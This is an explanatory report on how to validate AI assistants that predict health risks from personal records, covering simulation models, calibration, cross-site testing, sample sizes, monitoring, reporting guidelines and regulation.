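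An N-of-1 trial repeats a comparison within one person. *Personalization of Large Foundation Models for Health Interventions* (Konigorski, Vedder and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone with chronic pain who alternates weekly between two medications and rates the pain every day. The result applies to that person, even if the other medication works better on average.

Suppose pain averages one point lower on the first drug across six pairs of weeks, and this difference has a standard deviation of 1.2 points between pairs. The 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 2.3, so after 12 weeks the person can't rule out that the drugs are equally good. After 24 weeks with the same results, the interval would be 0.2 to 1.8. The method suits stable conditions and treatments whose effects start and stop quickly. It cannot show whether a statin will prevent one man's heart attack, because he cannot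 spend the same ten years both on and off the drug.

Konigorski and colleagues propose that an AI model suggest treatments and estimate its uncertainty, with an N-of-1 trial to follow when the uncertainty is high. They haven't tested this combination. They also cite the failed schizophrenia models as evidence that personalisation and validity in new settings are inherently in conflict, although overfitting is a better-supported explanation. Their case for N-of-1 trials doesn't depend on that conflict, because a model trained on many people seldom has data on how a particular person responds to a change of treatment.

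### Simulated treatments in intensive care

Some developers hope to estimate treatment effects by simulation. In *TWICE*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the intensive-care records of 127,332 patients at Mass General Brigham. Like the whole-history models described earlier, it estimates risks from simulated futures. Its average c-statistic over 19 prediction tasks was 0.836, about the same as that of the best of 144 models trained for those tasks (0.834).

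In seven clinical scenarios, the researchers then wrote a treatment order into each patient's record, simulated 50 futures, and compared them with futures simulated without the order. Five scenarios began with an event that usually prompts treatment: high potassium, low blood sugar, low blood pressure, low oxygen on a ventilator, or the start of ventilation. The other two imitated published randomised trials. The researchers decided in advance what effect each order should have, and they included an inert drug and treatments that should worsen the patient's condition.

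| Order written into the record | Expected effect | Change in predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin, for high potassium | Low blood sugar more likely | +3.1 points |
| Dexmedetomidine, a sedative, at the start of ventilation | Slow heart rate more likely | +3.3 points |
| Pantoprazole, a stomach drug | No change | Detectable effects of at most 0.6 points |
| Insulin, for high potassium | Potassium below 5.5 mmol/L more likely | +1.8 points |
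| Potassium chloride, for high potassium | Potassium below 5.5 mmol/L less likely | +1.3 points |
| Norepinephrine, for low blood pressure | Adequate blood pressure more likely | −1.4 points |

The model reproduced all four side effects the researchers specified, and the inert drug barely changed its forecasts. But the model could not reliably distinguish a treatment from its opposite. Potassium chloride adds potassium, yet in the simulations it appeared to help almost as much as insulin. The opposite treatment did not make the simulated patients worse in any of the four scenarios that included one.

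Lyu and colleagues attribute this to confounding by indication, the same problem that affected the blood-pressure drugs in the PREDICT model. Doctors order norepinephrine when blood pressure is low and not recovering, so in the records an order predicts continued low blood pressure. Doctors seldom order a drug for its side effects, so a model can learn those effects more easily. Two standard statistical methods did no better, so changing the model without changing the data would probably not fix the problem.

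The imitation trials were also weak evidence. One real trial had found that a muscle-relaxing drug did not change mortality in patients with severe lung injury, and the simulation gave the same result. But no order changed the predicted risk of death by more than 2.5 points in either imitation trial, so the model would probably have matched any trial that found no effect. The other real trial found that dexamethasone reduced deaths among ventilated COVID-19 patients, with a rate ratio of 0.64. The simulation gave a risk ratio of 0.95, with an interval that included no effect. Some of the gap may be because the simulation counted deaths in hospital and the trial counted deaths within 28 days.

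A consumer assistant with access to years of records would have the same difficulty, and probably a worse one, because records from ordinary life are less complete than intensive care records. Even if its forecasts were accurate, it could still be wrong about what a change of treatment would do.

### Where the comparison with clinical models stops

A clinical prediction model has a fixed output until someone edits the equation. Delphi-2M and similar models also have fixed weights, and registers record the diagnoses they predict. A chat assistant's output changes much more easily. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), a clinical AI system changes whenever developers update its model, instructions or tools, or when the templates of the records it reads change.

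A model's earlier answers in a conversation can also affect its later ones. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model repeatedly estimated the risk that an intensive-care patient would need continuous medication to raise blood pressure within 24 hours. When the model could see its own previous assessment, its error increased in 46.7% of 4,444 later assessments and decreased in 28.8%. A test that asks each question in a new conversation would therefore not measure the errors of an assistant that has already given an opinion.

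A more basic obstacle is that advice may not specify an outcome. Suppose an assistant tells a user with chest pain, "This is probably a strained muscle, so rest for a few days." Like other prose advice, this sentence gives no numerical probability, and it names no event or period. Its calibration is undefined until someone chooses an event, such as a heart attack within 30 days, and gets a probability for it. They also have to specify whether the probability assumes that the user rests or goes to hospital, because the risks may differ.

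Whether advice seems reasonable can depend on the event used to judge it. The same advice may seem reasonable if three in 1,000 people who receive it have a heart attack within 30 days, but careless if 60 in 1,000 receive some heart diagnosis within a year. Other advice, such as how to prepare for an appointment or which of two treatments fits a person's priorities, has no natural event to count.

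## How to validate a model that uses a person's own records

Validating an assistant that reads a person's records starts with choosing an event to predict, because a tester can't measure the calibration of advice like "rest for a few days", which doesn't predict a specific event. Statisticians already recommend most of the remaining steps for clinical prediction models. The others are extensions, needed because a chat assistant has a prompt, accepts records of any length and changes often.

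| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Name the users, the event and the time horizon | Recommended for clinical models |
| Freeze the model, prompt and record format | Recommended for the model, an extension for the prompt and format |
| Cut each record at a past date and score predictions against what followed | Recommended for clinical models; checking for memorised data is an extension |
| Leave out whole sites in turn | Recommended for clinical models |
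| Report calibration by group | Recommended for groups such as sex and ethnicity, newer for similarity to the development data, an extension for completeness of record |
| Test what the record contributes | Extension |
| Set rules for withholding an estimate | Extension |
| Monitor and update | Recommended for clinical models |
| Run a trial of the effect on users | Recommended but rare |

### The users, the event and the time horizon

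In *Targeted validation*, Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should name the population and setting in which people will use a model before looking for data that match. Their example is T-MACS, which estimates whether an emergency patient with chest pain is having a heart attack. Its developers built and tested it in Manchester, so their test is the right evidence for a Manchester hospital. A London hospital would need a new test, although the equation is the same. A later test in Australia and New Zealand adds little for either hospital.

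An assistant that answers any question needs a separate validation for each kind of prediction. For example, one validation might test the predicted risk of a heart attack within 30 days among American adults who ask about chest pain and have connected at least one hospital record, given the care they usually receive. Emergency patients would be the wrong people to test this on, because many people who ask an assistant about chest pain never go to hospital. No company can do this for every possible question, so it makes sense to start with those where a wrong answer does the most harm.

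When no test data match the target population, Sperrin and colleagues call the mismatch a validation gap and suggest reweighting the test results to resemble that population. Suppose a model's O:E ratio is 1.0 for people with full records and 1.8 for people with sparse ones, and both groups have the same average predicted risk. If 20% of the test patients and 60% of the product's users have sparse records, the overall ratio is 1.16 in the test and 1.48 after reweighting. Reweighting corrects only for differences that the tester has measured.

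They also argue that careful internal validation can be enough when the development data are large and represent the intended users. This is reasonable for one hospital's own model but hard to apply to an assistant trained on general text.

### Freezing the model, prompt and record format

An assistant's estimate depends on its hidden instructions, its randomness settings, any connected tools, and the software that selects and orders entries from the person's records. Zhan and colleagues got very different predictions when they reworded a question, so a small edit to the instructions could mean that an earlier validation no longer applies. The tester should save all of these components and, if any of them changes, treat the assistant as a new model until a retest shows otherwise.

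Language models can also give different answers to the same input, as *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* points out. A tester should ask each question several times and score each answer separately. Scoring the average of ten answers would make the assistant look more accurate than it is for a user, who sees only one.

Published studies often leave out details another team would need to repeat the test. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, a 2026 review of eight studies, found that none reported its prompts in full. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, a review in kidney medicine, also found that researchers often did not report how they had prompted the model.

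### Scoring old records against what followed

The quickest test uses records whose outcomes are already known. The tester chooses a past date, removes everything staff recorded after it, asks the assistant to estimate the risk and compares the estimate with what happened next.

The filter should use the date on which each entry first appeared in the record. A hospital may add a diagnosis code weeks after a stay but date it to the day of admission, so a filter based on the date of the illness would let in information that was not yet available at the time of the prediction. In their guide to external validation, Riley and colleagues give the same rule for ordinary models, saying that one meant for use before surgery must not use anything learned during the operation.

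A language model may also have memorised a public dataset during training. Testing it on private records with outcomes later than its last training date avoids this. Private records with older outcomes can still give the model an unfair advantage, because its training text may describe later events. For example, a model trained on text from 2025 has information about the pandemic that followed a record ending in January 2020. Comparing results for outcomes before and after the training date would show how much this matters.

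The choice of date also changes the event rate. People tend to ask about chest pain when they have it, so their 30-day risk is higher then than on a randomly chosen day. Evaluators can avoid all these problems by saving real questions and estimates now and waiting for the outcomes. This works well for a 30-day risk but is far too slow for a ten-year one.

Testers can learn something about prose advice that gives no probability by comparing outcomes between people who were advised differently. Suppose 20,000 people ask an assistant about chest pain, and it tells 15,000 of them that they can wait and 5,000 to get urgent care. If 45 people in the first group and 250 in the second have a heart attack within 30 days, the rates are 0.3% and 5%. Doctors can then judge whether 0.3% is acceptable for people told to wait. The comparison doesn't show whether the advice helped, because some people in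 the second group may have avoided a heart attack by going to hospital.

### Leaving out whole sites in turn

Many developers hold back a random sample of patients for testing. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, advise against this in most cases, partly because it wastes data and partly because a disappointed developer can split the data again until the result looks good. For data from several hospitals or regions, they recommend internal-external cross-validation:

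1. Set one site aside.
2. Build the model on all the other sites, repeating every modelling step.
3. Measure discrimination and calibration at the site left out.
4. Repeat until every site has been the test site once.
5. Build the final model on all the data.

The ISARIC 4C deterioration model, which predicts whether adults in hospital with COVID-19 will get worse, was validated with data from 74,944 patients in nine UK regions. Its c-statistic was between 0.75 and 0.77 in every region.

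A 2026 study of respiratory infections at seven hospitals in Sichuan, China, was less reassuring. *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models* reports an AUC of 0.77 in internal validation and an average of 0.68 at the hospitals left out. The model lost 32% of its advantage over chance, about three times the median loss in the Tufts registry. All seven hospitals used the same surveillance protocol and laboratory workflow, so the loss could be larger where these differ.

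The tester should report how much the results vary between sites as well as the average. For the O:E ratio, the calculation uses logarithms:

95% prediction interval for log(O:E) = m ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here m is the average across sites, τ is the standard deviation of the true values between sites, SE is the standard error of m, and t comes from the t-distribution. With ten sites, an average O:E ratio of 1, τ = 0.3 and SE = 0.1, t is 2.31 and the interval runs from 0.48 to 2.1. The model would be right on average across sites, but the actual risk at the next site could plausibly be half or twice the prediction.

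A tester can keep the large language model fixed and leave out one hospital at a time when estimating the recalibration, since retraining the model for each hospital left out is impractical. With ten hospitals, this shows whether a correction learned at nine works at the tenth.

*Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* notes that the method requires a large dataset from many centres and usually isn't independent, because the model's developers run it themselves. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies* points out that the method also can't guarantee performance in kinds of setting missing from the data. A consumer product will have users whose clinics are unlike any of the test sites.

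### Calibration for different kinds of user

An assistant with a good overall calibration curve may still give poor estimates to unusual people, so testers should also report calibration for separate groups. They can form these groups by similarity to the development data, using the kind of score that Azizmalayeri and colleagues calculated for heart-valve patients. Azizmalayeri and colleagues consider errors among people who resemble the development patients especially worrying, because a difference in patient characteristics can't explain those errors. With a language model, the tester has no list of development patients and would have to measure similarity to the people in the validation data. The estimate for a user who resembles few of those people is essentially untested.

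Testers could also group people by how complete their records are, based on the years covered and the sources included, such as general practice, hospital, pharmacy and laboratory. People with sparse records often have unrecorded outcomes, so testers need a separate source for outcomes, such as a death register or a follow-up survey.

Collins and colleagues also expect separate results for groups defined by characteristics such as sex and ethnicity, because a model's accuracy can differ between groups. In an earlier comparison of two heart-disease models, the Framingham model overestimated risk in men of all ages, while QRISK2, an earlier version of QRISK3, was slightly miscalibrated for older people.

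### How many users a test needs

The rule of thumb of 100 to 200 events comes from Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*. If the tester wants 100 events in a particular group, the number of users to follow is

users = 100 / (event rate × group's share of users)

For an event that affects 1% of people and a group that makes up 2% of users, this gives 100 / (0.01 × 0.02) = 500,000 users, 10,000 of them in the group.

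| Group's share of users | Event rate 10% | Event rate 1% | Event rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 2% | 50,000 | 500,000 | 5 million |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |

Most medical datasets are far smaller than this. In *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, a dataset of 20,413 patients includes 508 Asian patients. If the event rate were 1%, about five of the Asian patients would have the event.

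Even 100 events give only a rough answer. If a model correctly expects 100 events, the observed number will usually be between 80 and 120, so the test can't reliably detect a model that is wrong by 10%. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, treat the 100-event rule as a starting point and calculate the sample size for each model. For the ISARIC 4C deterioration model, they calculated that a 95% interval for the calibration slope no wider than 0.3 requires 949 patients, 408 of whom get worse.

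They also simulated many validations of the same model, assuming its predictions were perfectly calibrated. With 100 events, the calibration curves differed by 20 to 25 percentage points across most levels of risk. With 408 events, they differed by 5 to 15 points. A small study can therefore make a good model look badly calibrated, or hide a serious fault.

### What the record contributes

Good calibration doesn't show that an assistant uses the record well, since it could get the same result from age and sex alone. Testers can find out by asking the same question about the same people with different material in the prompt:

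| What the assistant receives | Purpose of the comparison |
|---|---|
| No record | Baseline |
| Short summary | Measures the value of the main facts |
| Full record | Measures the value of the remaining detail |
| Record of another person of the same age and sex | Predictions should get worse if the assistant uses personal details |
| Full record with one source deleted | Estimates should not fall as if the person had been healthy |

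Sayres and colleagues compared the first three conditions using ratings of the answers, whereas a validation would compare predictions with outcomes. Their clinicians most often found problems in how the assistant handled gaps and contradictions in the record, which is a good reason to add a test with a source deleted.

Swapping records should barely change the average prediction, as with the shuffled histories in the Delphi-2M study, so the tester needs to compare the c-statistic or Brier score. Without matching on age and sex, the predictions could get worse just because the assistant had the wrong age.

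For the deletion test, suppose 40 of 10,000 people develop septicaemia within a year, and the assistant predicts 40 cases from their full records. The tester then deletes all the hospital entries. The same 40 people still develop septicaemia, so if the assistant now predicts only five cases, the O:E ratio rises from 1 to 8 because the assistant has treated missing data as evidence of good health.

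The tester can repeat this test after adding a statement to the prompt that the user hasn't connected any hospital records. A well-calibrated assistant's estimates would again add up to about 40 cases, but they would be closer together because the assistant has less information about each person. If the statement fixes the problem, the developer can include it in the prompt for users with missing sources.

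### When to withhold an estimate

Sometimes an assistant's most accurate response is that it has too little information to give a useful number. In their paper on uncertainty, Riley and colleagues suggest calculating how much of a person's uncertainty distribution lies on each side of the treatment threshold. If 60% lies below and 40% above, the doctor might gather more information before acting. They say that an interval from 8.1% to 89.1%, for example, may be too wide to inform a decision, and accept that doctors and patients may reasonably decide not to use a model.

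A developer could turn this into rules before the validation starts. The assistant would give no number if an essential fact is missing or out of date, if the user resembles too few people in the validation data, if the interval extends well above and below the threshold, or if nobody has validated predictions of that event. It could then ask for the missing fact, give the event rate for a broader group or suggest seeing a clinician. The assistant should warn about possible emergencies whether or not it can give a number.

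Rules for withholding estimates can make a model look better than it is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 users have an event, and the assistant withholds an estimate from 100 users who account for 30 of those events. If it expects 20 events among the other 900, its ratio of observed to expected events (O:E) is 1. But 30% of the people without an estimate had an event, compared with 2.2% of everyone else. Testers should report how many people in each group got no estimate and what happened to them.

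### Monitoring, updates and trials

Sperrin and colleagues point out that people always use a model some time after its validation. Van Calster and colleagues recommend validating a model locally before a hospital starts using it, then monitoring and updating it regularly.

The time horizon determines how quickly monitoring can detect a problem. Suppose an assistant estimates the 30-day risk of an event for 10,000 people every month and predicts 100 events in total. If the number of events falls by a fifth, the tester will see about 80 in the first month, which could be chance. After three months, the tester will see about 240 instead of 300, and that gap is almost certainly not due to chance. For a ten-year prediction, outcomes arrive far too slowly for this kind of monitoring. The tester can instead follow shorter-term outcomes and watch for changes in the inputs, such as a hospital that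 stops sending laboratory results.

When event rates drift, developers can use temporal recalibration, which Collins and colleagues describe as estimating predictor effects from all years of data but baseline risk from the most recent period. This works badly if the rate fell because users acted on the assistant's warnings, since the lower baseline risk would then remove those warnings.

A randomised trial can measure the effect of those warnings, but trials of rare outcomes have to be very large. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in heart attacks from 1.0% to 0.9%, a trial would need about 148,000 people in each group. A smaller trial could measure more common outcomes, such as how quickly people with serious symptoms reach a doctor or how many make unnecessary emergency visits. Companies could also release an update to a randomly chosen half of users first, to test whether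 it changes these outcomes.

### Personal calibration for repeated outcomes

A ten-year risk of heart attack can't be given a personal calibration curve, because each person supplies only one outcome. Combining predictions of different events doesn't help much. If an assistant makes 100 unrelated predictions about one man with an average risk of 5%, the predicted total is five events, but anywhere from one to nine would be unsurprising.

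Outcomes that recur every day are different. Suppose a woman with diabetes wears a glucose sensor, and an assistant forecasts each evening whether her glucose will go above a certain level the next morning. After 100 forecasts of 50%, the standard error of the observed frequency is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

If the forecasts are well calibrated for her, her glucose will usually go above that level on 40 to 60 of the 100 mornings. The test would probably detect an error of 15 percentage points, but not one of five. Reducing the standard error to two points would take 625 forecasts, or nearly two years at one a day. If the forecasts vary between 10% and 90%, there will be fewer at each probability, so the test will take longer.

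Errors on successive days may also be correlated, for instance during a week of illness. If the correlation is 0.3 between one day and the next and shrinks by the same factor with each further day, 100 forecasts are only as informative as 54 independent ones, and the standard error rises to 6.8 points.

A developer can correct the forecasts for one person by combining her data with what is known about other users:

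correction = observed difference × τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true differences between users. Suppose τ is four points, and her glucose went above the level on 60 of the 100 mornings. The observed difference is ten points, with a standard error of five, so the correction is 10 × 16/41, or about four points. The next forecast of 50% becomes 54%. As she collects more data, the correction depends more on her own results, but a new medicine or diet could make the older forecasts irrelevant.

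This kind of calibration has received less attention in reporting guidelines. TRIPOD-Cluster, the checklist for data from several sites, excludes repeated measurements of the same person, according to Debray and colleagues.

### What reporting guidelines and device law require

Three published tools cover parts of this procedure. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) presents a checklist for studies of prediction models. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) extends it to language models. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) helps reviewers judge whether a study's methods make its results unreliable. It has 16 questions about a model's development and 18 about its evaluation, according to a guide of the same title by Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026).

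| Tool | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Intended users, outcome and time horizon, differences between sites, results for key subgroups, poor or missing input data | How to carry out the evaluation; prompts |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Model version, last training date, prompts, settings, date of use for closed models, unavailable input data | Any item on calibration or on results by subgroup |
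| PROBAST+AI | Quality and risk of bias in the choice of participants, predictors, outcome and analysis | Advice in prose, which is not a prediction model |

A study could therefore follow every item of TRIPOD-LLM without reporting whether its predicted risks were right. Researchers who ask an assistant for probabilities should use both TRIPOD checklists. Neither checklist has an item for swapping records between people or deleting a source.

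Medical device law applies only to some of these products. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its manufacturer intends for purposes such as diagnosis, prediction or prognosis, and US law also defines a device by its intended use. The companies' disclaimers about diagnosis may therefore keep their health assistants outside the strictest rules. Neither law requires a minimum number of events per group or a particular calibration slope, so a product can qualify as a device without passing the tests described here.

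### Cost, privacy and frequent updates

Following 500,000 users is more practical than it sounds, because they make up under 0.2% of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week. A tester who can identify members of the 2% group in advance needs to follow only 10,000 of them. The assistant doesn't have to make a prediction for all 10,000 either. The tester could run it on the 100 people who had the event and a random 1,000 of the other 9,900, then weight those 1,000 to represent all 9,900. With a typical spread of predicted risks, this raises the standard error of the O:E ratio only from about 10% to about 11%.

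Finding out what happened to people is harder. A user's connected records will show later diagnoses, but people who die or disconnect their accounts stop supplying data. An assistant could appear to overestimate the risk of death because some deaths are missing from the records. Linking the records to death registers and insurance claims would reduce this problem, at some expense.

Linking more data makes the privacy objection stronger. Hospitals could partly answer it by running a frozen copy of the assistant on their own computers and returning only the numbers of expected and observed events in each group. Testers can add these counts across hospitals without seeing any records.

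This approach has drawbacks. Companies may refuse to hand over a copy of their model, and a count of two events in a small group could identify someone. Hospitals often suppress such small counts, but calibration is least certain for these groups. Asking users for consent protects them better, although those who agree may be healthier or have fuller records than those who refuse.

The strongest objection to a one-year validation is that updates are frequent, so a company could replace its model before the validation ended. Developers can shorten the process by keeping a set of old records with known outcomes and running every new version on it before release. If the new version's predictions differ little from the old version's in every group, the earlier evidence still mostly applies. If they differ a lot, developers can use the known outcomes to check immediately whether calibration has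 improved or worsened.

The stored records will gradually become outdated, and developers who test many versions on them may choose one that suits those records by chance. Later models' training data might also include the records. Replacing part of the records every few months and reserving another part for an outside tester would limit these problems.

Companies could also separate the part that estimates risk from the part that writes the answer. They could then improve the assistant's style every week and change the risk estimates only after a full validation. US law has allowed something similar for medical devices since 2022. The Food and Drug Administration can approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes, and changes within the plan then don't need a new application.
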